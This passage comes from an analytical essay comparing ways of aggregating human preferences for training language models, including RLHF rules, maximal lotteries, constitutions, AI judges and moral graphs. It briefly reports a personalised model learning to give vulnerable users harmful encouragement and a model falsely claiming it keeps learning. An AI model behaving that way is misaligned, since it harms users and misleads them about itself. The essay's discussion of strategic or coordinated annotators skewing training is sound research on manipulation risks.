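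Putting the worst-off first can mean a large loss for everyone else. Suppose 98 per cent of people value response A at 1 and B at 0.6, while 2 per cent value A at 0.1 and B at 0.2. A averages 0.982 and B averages 0.592, but a max-min rule picks B because its lowest value is 0.2 and A's is 0.1. Each member of the majority loses 0.4 so that each member of the minority can gain 0.1, and the majority is 49 times as large.

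Defenders of the rule would reply that the averages don't show who loses. With B, the people who give something up still get 0.6, three times as much as the people who gain. Choosing A would halve what the worst-off get, from 0.2 to 0.1, to benefit people who are already doing better. This argument is stronger if 0.1 means dangerous medical advice than if it means a dull poem.

The max-min rule also compares scores between groups, but votes don't show how one group's scores compare with another's. Only score differences matter in a Bradley-Terry model, so the minority's reward model could give A a score of 0.7 and B a score of 0.8 and still predict the same votes. The max-min rule would then pick A. A developer has to choose a common zero, for instance by measuring each group's improvement over the reference policy, and that choice can decide the result.

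A less extreme option is to maximise the product of everyone's values, called Nash welfare. Low values reduce a product more than they reduce an average, but the lowest value alone doesn't determine the choice. In the 98-2 example, this rule picks A. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes a method by Zhong and colleagues that learns a separate reward for each party and can then train one policy to maximise the average, the product or the minimum.

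One person can have enormous influence over both the minimum and the product. A single person with a value of zero brings both to zero, whatever everyone else has, as *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) points out. A campaigner could exploit this by labelling as if the responses she opposes were worthless to her. Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example in which an annotator gains by lying to MaxMin-RLHF. Sorting annotators into groups makes this harder for one person, but a few people who coordinate could form their own group, with labels that look like those of a minority the model really does serve badly.

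Another rule maximises the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) compares it with three other rules for 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment dataset. Maximising the average alone, ordinary RLHF and a strategyproof rule based on following a random annotator each harmed some people. The guaranteed minimum prevented this but lowered the average, and a stricter minimum lowered it more.

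### When majority preferences form a circle

Suppose 35 per cent of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, 40 per cent rank them B, C, A, and 25 per cent rank them C, A, B. Then 60 per cent prefer A to B, 75 per cent prefer B to C, and 65 per cent prefer C to A. A Bradley-Terry model can't represent this cycle, and if it is trained on equal numbers of comparisons of each pair, it gives B the highest score. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that produces all three equally often, the trained policy produces B about 90 per cent of the time, although most people prefer A to B.

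A maximal lottery deals with the circle by assigning each response a probability, chosen so that no other set of probabilities would beat it on average. Here the probabilities are 50 per cent for A, 30 per cent for B and 20 per cent for C. Against a rival that always writes B, A wins 60 per cent of votes, B wins 50 per cent and C wins 25 per cent, so the lottery wins exactly half on average. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), Kreweras first considered such lotteries in 1965, and Fishburn proposed them independently and studied them in more detail in 1984.

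Munos and colleagues apply the same idea to language models in Nash learning from human feedback. The method uses estimates of how often people prefer one response to another, without first converting them to scores. The goal is a policy that no other policy would beat on average, with both policies kept close to the reference.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under its model of people's preferences, the chance of at least one circle approaches 100% as the number of possible responses grows. But a circle among three poor responses hardly matters if a fourth response beats them all.

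*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues that maximal lotteries suit language models partly because they can give several responses a chance of being picked when people disagree. With only two responses, though, both have a chance only in an exact tie. If 51 out of 100 people prefer A to B, a maximal lottery always picks A, and if two of them switch to B, it always picks B. If the split is 90 to 10, 41 people would have to switch to reverse the result.

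Maximal lotteries avoid some of the other problems with Bradley-Terry scores. Switching one vote on a nearly unanimous pair moves a Bradley-Terry score gap much further than it would on a more evenly split pair. Maximal lotteries use vote shares directly, so the switch counts for no more than on any other pair. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) also lists consistency under duplication as one of their properties, so adding ten exact copies of a stock reply doesn't change how the other responses fare. But maximal lotteries are still vulnerable to mistakes about rare responses. If the only two comparisons with an obscure investment product favour it by mistake, it will appear to beat ordinary answers every time.

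The table compares six rules on the 98-2 example and on the earlier 90-10 example, in which 90 per cent of people value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while 10 per cent value A at 0 and B at 1. The results assume that there is no KL penalty and that everyone votes for the response they value more.

| Rule | 98-2 example | 90-10 example |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average value | A | B |
| Highest median value | A | A |
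| Max-min | B | B |
| Nash welfare | A | B |
| Bradley-Terry | A | A |
| Maximal lottery | A | A |

The average and Nash welfare favor the minority's choice only when the minority has a lot to lose. But to apply them, a developer needs to know how much each annotator values each option, not just how they voted.

### What can a rule guarantee?

Researchers also judge rules by axioms, properties that a reasonable rule should have. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the result ranks it higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority's preferences between pairs of responses form a ranking without cycles, the result matches that ranking.

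In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study reward models that score responses by a weighted sum of fixed features. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) restates their theorem that fitting such a model with any of a broad class of losses, including the Bradley-Terry loss, can violate both axioms.

It may seem strange that a reward model could go against a unanimous vote, but shared features make it possible. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators like warmth and dislike detail almost as much, while 40 per cent have the opposite taste. Everyone prefers a response with equally more of both. The data contain 100 votes on each of three pairs:

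| Difference between the responses | Votes |
|---|---|
| 2 points of warmth | 60 for the warmer one |
| 1 point of detail | 60 for the less detailed one |
| 0.05 points of both | 100 for the one with more |

The best Bradley-Terry fit gives warmth a weight of about 0.23 and detail −0.30. These add up to −0.07, so the model scores the response that all 100 people chose slightly lower than the other one. The two responses barely differ, so the unanimous votes have little effect on the weights. The error matters more for a new pair that differs by a full point in both features. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that is equally likely to write either response, the trained policy writes the one everyone likes less about twice as often as the other.

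A language model learns its own features during training, so it may avoid this mistake. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry training respects unanimous preferences if the reward model can give each response any score. It still violates majority consistency, as in the earlier example where the plain answer outranked the joke that most people preferred. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), Ge and colleagues adapted a different voting rule to satisfy the axioms even with fixed features.

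No rule can have every desirable property. Lambert cites Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem that no voting rule can turn individual preferences into a collective one while meeting a few basic fairness conditions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats such theorems only as a warning about preference training, because they don't apply to it directly.

Gölz and colleagues use a different standard called distortion, which is the highest possible ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value a method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that in the worst case, people get half the average value they could have had. The table converts their results into the share of the best average value that a method can guarantee, assuming unlimited data and no KL penalty. Here s again measures how decisively people choose.

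| s | Nash learning | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 85% |
| 5 | 39% | 16% |
| 10 | 20% | 4% |

When each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee more than Nash learning does. To see why, suppose 20 per cent of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 80 per cent value it at 0 and all others at 0.1. With s = 5, the votes on every pair split almost exactly evenly, so a developer can't tell from them which response is special. Yet its average value is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the others. If the developer collected several comparisons from each person, the same people would keep choosing the special response, which could help identify it.

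Nash learning keeps the same guarantee when the policy has to stay close to the reference. By design, its policy gets at least half the votes against any other policy within that limit, including the one with the highest average value. People are more likely to choose responses they value more, so a policy that gets half the votes against that one can't have a much lower average value. RLHF has no comparable guarantee, and its worst-case distortion under a KL limit grows exponentially with s, in cases like the earlier one where a few strong preferences put the wrong response ahead.

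But a good average doesn't ensure that a small group does well. A policy could achieve 98 per cent of the best average value while giving nothing to 2 per cent of people.

### Separate models for groups or individuals

Developers can avoid some of these conflicts by giving different people different responses. If half of users value response A at 1 and response B at 0, and the other half do the reverse, any policy that treats everyone alike has an average value of 0.5. Giving each user their preferred response raises the average to 1.

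Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, propose a way to do this when the system knows which groups a user belongs to. A person can be both a nurse and a parent, for example, and with 20 overlapping groups there could be more than a million combinations. The method keeps a set of response probabilities for each group and combines those of the user's groups, so it doesn't have to train a policy for every combination. With enough data, each group gets the same distortion guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population.

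Covering small groups still takes a lot of data, because the limit on the error depends on the number of annotators in the group. Achieving the same limit for a group of 2 per cent as for a group of 50 per cent takes 25 times as many annotators overall. Brodkey and colleagues tested the method without a language model, on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison from each person for training. Distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

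Training a separate reward model for each person preserves minority preferences that the majority's labels would outweigh in a shared model, but it offers less protection against mistakes. Each model may have only a handful of labels on any subject, so each label has more effect and a few misclicks can look like a firm preference.

Sorting people into groups gives each model more data, but some people may be put in the wrong group. Suppose members of one group pick the shorter response 80 per cent of the time and members of another pick it 20 per cent of the time. Assigning people by their labels would put someone with five labels in the wrong group about 6 per cent of the time, and someone with one label 20 per cent of the time. The developer also has to choose the number of groups. If there are only two, people with a third set of preferences will still be assigned to one of them.

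Strategic labels do less damage when they affect only the person who gives them. If the campaigner against share-dealing has her own reward model, she can change only the advice she receives. This protection is weaker if the models share parameters or she can influence a whole group. A personal model can also learn to give vulnerable users the harmful encouragement they reward, as the policy in Williams and colleagues' simulation did.

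Some decisions can't differ between users. If a chatbot refuses to help one person make a weapon but helps another, the refusal protects nobody. Developers may also want to combine separately trained models into one system, and they would then have to choose a rule for combining preferences again.

Experiments that compare such rules on language models are still small. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) uses three copies of a 0.5-billion-parameter model, each trained towards a different attribute that human annotators had scored. In every round, each model averages its neighbours' probabilities for two responses, then trains towards its own attribute while staying close to that average. The experiment compares two settings for how strongly the models influence each other. It takes the annotators' scores as given and doesn't fit a reward model,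 so it doesn't test how mistaken or strategic comparisons would affect the result.

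## Are written principles and deliberation more robust than labels?

Developers can ask people how a model should behave in general, instead of asking them to judge particular responses. Written answers make unusual views easier for outsiders to find. But a few people usually write or edit the principles, and an AI model usually applies them. One person's wording, or the way one model applies it, can then affect far more of the training data than an ordinary annotator could.

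### Example answers

The simplest alternative to comparisons is to have people write good answers and train the model to imitate them, as OpenAI did in the first stage of InstructGPT. The loss for an example answer, −log π(y | x), is lowest on average when the model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the examples. If one writer in ten recommends paying off the loan, the model learns to recommend that a tenth of the time. Preference training with β = 0.1 could turn the same split into odds of 3.5 billion to one against that recommendation.

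A model trained by imitation therefore repeats both minority views and mistakes roughly as often as they appear in its examples. If two of 1,000 example answers about loans recommend an obscure investment product by mistake, the model recommends it 0.2 per cent of the time. To make it the usual answer, someone would have to supply more than half of the examples on the topic, though that might be only one or two if the topic is rare. Outsiders can't check any of this unless the developer publishes the examples, and later preference training can change how often the model gives each answer.

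### Principles and an AI judge

In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and an AI model uses them to choose the better response in each pair. These choices replace human labels in training. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, reproduce the 58 principles that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. In their own training runs, they used the principles to train for harmlessness but still used human comparisons to train for helpfulness.

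Repeating an idea in a constitution can give it more weight, and anyone who reads the list of principles can notice the repetition. Four of the 58 principles favour the response least likely to offend people outside the West or from less industrialised countries. If training picks one principle at random for each pair, about 7 per cent of the AI labels will be based on these four, compared with 1.7 per cent for a principle that appears once.

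It is much harder to see how the judge applies each principle. One principle favours the response that "least gives the impression of offering financial advice" but allows general questions about investment. In the loan example, a judge applying this principle could reasonably choose either response. Human annotators split seven to three, but a judge that always applies the principle the same way would give every similar pair the same label, and the reward model would learn from what looks like a unanimous preference.

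*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that Constitutional AI is more transparent than RLHF, because the public can read and debate the principles but can't see the reasons behind crowdworkers' choices. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, say that constitutions are slightly more explicit, but that it is hard to tell which principles produced a given response. Both points are sound. An outsider could find a principle that favours an unusual view, but would probably miss an unusual reading of an ordinary principle.

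General principles leave the most to the judge's interpretation. According to *C3AI* (2025), Kundu and colleagues found that a few general principles about the good of humanity produced fairly harmless assistants, while specific principles gave finer control. *C3AI* also notes that researchers had not yet studied how closely a trained model follows any particular principle in its constitution.

### Asking the public for principles

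Huang and colleagues tested whether the public could write the constitution instead. They recruited 1,002 US adults, chosen to represent the country by age, gender, income and region. They invited only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted spam. The filter also excluded people with no interest in AI, although the models may affect them too.

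Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements. They could agree, disagree or pass, and after 30 votes they could add their own statements. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers then removed duplicates and statements that were nonsensical, offensive, irrelevant or unintelligible, which left 275. Duplicates presumably account for much of the reduction, but some removals required judgement. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because their model couldn't report anything. A model with access to email could, so the statement may matter for other systems.

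### How bridging works

A simple vote would let a large group outvote a smaller one on every statement. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues used a form of bridging, which favours statements with support across different groups. Software compared everyone's votes and sorted the participants into two opinion groups, with about two-thirds in one and a third in the other. Each statement s then received a score for group-aware consensus:

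$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g} P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

A statement's score is the estimated share of one group that agrees with it multiplied by the estimated share of the other. Suppose 95 per cent of the larger group and 70 per cent of the smaller group agree with one statement, while 86 per cent of both groups agree with another. Both statements have about 86 per cent support overall, but the first scores 0.67 and the second 0.74. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. That put the cut-off at 0.723, so only the second statement would have been included.

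Bridging makes it easier to block a statement than to add one. A statement can reach a score of 0.723 only if at least 72.3 per cent of each group agrees, so opponents can block it if they make up 28 per cent of the smaller group, which is about a tenth of all participants.

A couple of votes could decide whether a statement near the cut-off is included. The average statement had at most about 139 votes, of which perhaps 49 came from the smaller group. If 95 per cent of the larger group and 39 of those 49 people agree, the statement scores 0.76. If two of the 39 change their minds, it scores 0.72 and falls below the cut-off.

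Bridging gives no special protection to a minority that doesn't form its own opinion group. If 2 per cent of participants strongly object to a statement that everyone else accepts, the statement still scores at least 0.94. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* reasonably describes the process as a kind of majority rule, although a statement needs a majority in both groups, not just overall.

### What the public constitution left out

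Some statements were left out of the constitution because few people agreed with them, such as "AI should be an ordained minister" and "AI should not give advice". Others divided the groups, including one that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both were among the researchers' own starting statements, and neither reached the constitution.

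The constitution leaves out both sides of the dispute between liberty and collective welfare. When a user's question involves that conflict, the AI judge still has to choose a response, but without guidance from the constitution. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model.

The finished constitution had 75 principles, and some look odd. One favours the response with "the least jealousy towards humans". Another favours the response "most likely to go along with the flow of conversation and questions without filter", which is hard to reconcile with a principle against encouraging unlawful acts. The researchers weighted all the principles equally, although they recognised that people probably care about some more than others. But these oddities are easy to find because the researchers published the statements, the votes and the final text.

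They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one written by the public and one by Anthropic. The constitutions shared about half their concepts. The models scored almost the same on general knowledge, mathematics and helpfulness. Human raters found the Anthropic version slightly more harmless, by 22 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 53 per cent of comparisons. The public version showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test.

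Replacing about half of the concepts changed most scores very little, so a single odd principle among 75 would probably have little effect on them. It could still matter on the questions it applies to. When the researchers asked the public model whether it could learn new things, it replied "Absolutely!" and said it was continuously learning. The other model correctly answered that it couldn't learn from new information after training. The researchers link the difference to a public principle that favours responses showing "learning from mistakes and improvement". A sensible-sounding principle with broad support may have taught the model to make a false claim. The researchers wrote this prompt and a few others to bring out differences between the models, so the example doesn't show how often principles have this effect.

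### How consistently do AI judges read the rules?

Some developers now write much longer documents. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the company's specification as a mixture of background values and explicit rules, with a process for changing them. The company also presents it as a public reference that people can use to criticise its models. A longer text can settle more cases, but its rules can also conflict. *Mind the Gap* (2026) warns that vague or conflicting principles leave annotators and training algorithms with a lot of discretion.

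In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) measured how much discretion AI judges have. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had AI models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the company's board, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs.

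Five OpenAI models answered the requests. Three judges, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read OpenAI's specification and decided whether each answer complied. Across 5,000 answers, each pair of judges agreed between 68 and 77 per cent of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.42. Claude found a problem with 48 per cent of the answers, compared with about 36 per cent for each of the others. Replacing one judge with another would therefore change between 23 and 32 per cent of the verdicts.

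The disagreements often came from reasonable differences in interpretation. When one user asked for a home-school science course that left out evolution and climate change, the OpenAI model provided one. The judge o3 accepted it because it contained no false statements, while Claude rejected it because leaving out well-established theories made it inaccurate. In another case, a model used a simplified example to explain how banks assess loan applications. Claude accepted the answer, but o3 faulted it for lacking a disclaimer that it wasn't professional financial advice.

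The rule for combining judges' verdicts also mattered. Among the requests that divided OpenAI's models most, all five answers failed in 9.7 per cent of cases under majority vote, and in 49.4 per cent when any one judge's objection was enough to fail an answer. One unusually strict judge could therefore have a large effect on training if the developer gave every judge a veto.

These requests were designed to be hard, so agreement on everyday questions is probably higher. Two of the three judges also came from companies that don't train their models on OpenAI's specification. A judge that OpenAI trained to apply it might be more consistent, but that wouldn't show that it interpreted the specification as intended.

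Zhang and colleagues suggest using disagreement between judges to find rules that need clearer wording or more examples. This is an advantage over labels, because a judge's explanation often points to a particular rule, while developers have to guess why annotators disagree. Outsiders can run the same test because OpenAI publishes the specification, but they can't see how closely training follows it. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were following the specification better, but that there was still "significant room for growth".

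### OpenAI's public-input exercise

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries who didn't read its specification for model behaviour. Each person ranked four responses to each of between 5 and 20 sensitive prompts and explained their choices. An AI model then ranked the same responses by applying the specification, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. The differences mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

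The 80 per cent figure may reflect the ranking model more than the specification. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. Its rankings might have matched participants' nearly as often without the specification. OpenAI gives no figure for that comparison.

OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes to its specification, some proposed by a researcher and others by an AI model. Its internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Participants who coordinated their rankings might get a change proposed, but they couldn't get it adopted without persuading the reviewers. This protects the specification against strategic labels, but it also gives a few employees the final decision.

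An unusual view could enter through OpenAI's choice of prompts, the responses it offered for ranking, or the AI model that proposed new rules. OpenAI published the participants' answers, so outsiders can look for other patterns in them. But it didn't ask participants whether the final wording reflected what they meant. It also focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for future research.

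### Interviewing people about their values

Klingefjord and colleagues think that labels and short principles both miss the reasons behind people's views. Their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, is to interview people about what matters to them in a particular situation, then ask which of those considerations are wiser than others.

They define values as criteria people use in making choices that aren't merely a means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant for a meal with an old friend may want one that is open and that is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the wish for quiet reflects a value, because intimacy is part of what the person cares about in friendship. Slogans such as "pro-life" and single words such as "freedom" don't count as values, since they give a model little guidance about what to do.

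In their trial, 500 people, representative of the US by age, sex and political affiliation, each chose one of three divisive prompts. In the first, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In the second, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave when he won't do his homework. The third is a question about what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

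A chatbot based on GPT-4 asked each participant what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. If the participant replied with a slogan, the chatbot asked about a choice they had made or about someone they admired, and what they or that person had paid attention to. It then wrote a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. For instance, a card on epistemic humility lists doubts about the evidence for a claim and the clarity that comes from separating facts from speculation. Participants could edit the card until they were satisfied. The software then merged cards that seemed to express the same value, which left 85 cards.

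GPT-4 then wrote short stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and judged whether the person in each had become wiser. In this method, a value is wiser if it clarifies what was important about the old one or balances it with something else that matters. If a majority said the person had become wiser, the researchers added a link from the old value to the new one for a particular context, such as "when advising someone in distress". The resulting "moral graph" had 100 links.

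The researchers used PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages, to find the best-supported values. Each value passes part of its score along its links to the values people judged wiser, so a link from a highly ranked value counts for more. The researchers left out links where people's judgements conflicted, which happened about 4 per cent of the time, and ignored one small loop of links in the graph.

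The process took a median of 15 minutes. Afterwards, 89.1 per cent of participants said they felt well represented. The researchers also showed participants where their own value had ended up, next to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89 per cent thought its position was fair.

### Does the moral graph resist outliers?

The interviews collect people's reasons, so they can distinguish between people who would give the same labels. With the graph, the religious annotator's value about debt could also be applied only to users who share his faith. But some cards may record a view that the interview itself suggested.

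Klingefjord and colleagues claim that the method resists slogans and pressure from political factions. They had an AI model rate how ideological each participant's opening message was, and found that the more ideological participants were just as likely to feel that their values expressed what they cared about. This shows that participants were satisfied, but not that the graph is hard to influence, because nobody tried. The researchers limit their claim to well-meaning people and leave malicious ones to later work.

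The method may resist some views by changing their content. One participant wrote that abortion is murder and that the girl shouldn't have one. Under the highest-ranked value in the religious part of the graph, "Faith-anchored personal growth", ChatGPT should instead consider the girl's relationship with her faith and her own conscience. The researchers see this as moving past ideology to the underlying value. But someone who believes that abortion is wrong is making a claim about what the girl should do, and advice to follow her conscience leaves that claim out. The researchers could reply that most participants, including ideological ones, thought the result fair. That answers the objection only if people's satisfaction with the process is enough when the result omits their original position.

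The campaigner against share-dealing could invent a story about a relative who lost his savings, although the researchers argue that a value is hard to fake because the interview asks about real choices. If several people told similar stories, they could get her preferred value into the graph. They would also have to win the judgements about wisdom, but only a few people make each judgement. With 500 participants reading three stories each, the 100 links had at most 15 judgements each on average. If a link passed by nine votes to six, two people could remove it by changing their votes.

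A single link can also determine which value ranks first. Suppose five values each have a link to value A and no links leading to them. With PageRank's usual setting, in which a value passes on 85 per cent of its score, A scores 5.25 times as much as each of the five. If people then judge a new value X wiser than A, X scores 5.46 times as much as each of the five and ranks first. This feature can help people with relevant experience, but it would also let a well-placed bad link raise a value's rank. On the abortion prompt, the value most often expressed by women who had considered an abortion rose in the PageRank results as more people took part, but fell slightly when the researchers counted direct votes.

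GPT-4 has more influence than any participant. It conducts the interviews, writes the cards, helps decide which cards to merge, and writes the stories that make one value look wiser than another. The researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They could measure this by showing some participants the same story with the change of values reversed.

### Are their criticisms of other methods fair?

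Klingefjord and colleagues argue that RLHF is vulnerable because an outsider could bribe annotators or influence their political views. But someone could also bribe the participants in their own study, who were recruited through a paid online service. Their point about visibility is stronger. They published their graph and can trace each leading value to what individual participants said, whereas it is very difficult to trace a model's behaviour to a particular comparison.

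They also criticise public constitutions as vague, and the principle "Choose the response that has the most good qualities" supports their case. Some of their other evidence is weaker. They list "The AI should not give advice" among the values that Collective Constitutional AI elicited, but Huang and colleagues rejected that statement for lack of support. To show that values cards give clearer guidance, they compare a conversation in which GPT-4 used the cards with one in which Claude 2.1 used a constitution. The conversations therefore differ in model as well as guidance, and the principles shown come from Anthropic's constitution, not the public one.

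They also ran two Polis exercises with 300 people each, and participants in the moral-graph trial rated their process better on every question about legitimacy than the Polis participants did. This may be simply because a personal interview makes people feel more heard than voting on short statements. The 89.1 per cent figure also means that about 55 people didn't say they felt well represented, and it doesn't show whether those people shared a view that the process handled badly.

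The researchers didn't train a model on the graph, which is the biggest gap. To do so, a developer would have to identify the context at each point in a conversation, find the best value for that context, and have people or an AI model rate how well each response follows that value. If an AI model gave the ratings, its quirks could affect all of them, as in Constitutional AI.

A direct test would add the same group of unusual or dishonest people to each process, train a model on each result, and compare how much each model's behaviour changed. Huang and colleagues, OpenAI, and Klingefjord and colleagues didn't run this test. Their exercises also involved little discussion between participants. Polis users voted on each other's statements, and people in the moral-graph trial read stories about each other's values, but neither group debated them.

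| Method | Where an unusual view can enter | Who could change the result | What outsiders can see | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | Any annotator's choices | A few people on a rare topic, many on a common one | Little, unless the data are public | Many experiments with wrong or malicious labels |
| Example answers | The text of any example | Whoever writes most of the examples on a topic | Little, unless the data are public | Follows from the training loss |
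| Constitutional AI | The authors' wording and the judge's reading of it | One author, or whoever picks the judge | The principles, but not how the judge applies them | Models with half-different constitutions had similar scores on most tests |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Starting statements, votes, moderation and editing | Two voters near the cut-off, or the researchers | Statements, votes and final text | One trained model, no test with dishonest participants |
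| Specification with AI judges | Vague or conflicting rules | The authors, or whoever picks the judge | The text, and how other judges read it | Kappa of 0.42 between judges on hard cases |
| OpenAI's public input | Choice of prompts, the AI ranker and proposed rules | Internal reviewers | Participants' answers and the published specification | About 80% agreement, final wording not checked with participants |
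| Moral Graph Elicitation | Interviews, GPT-4's stories and judgements of wisdom | A few people judging an important link | Values and the links between them | 89.1% felt represented, no model trained |
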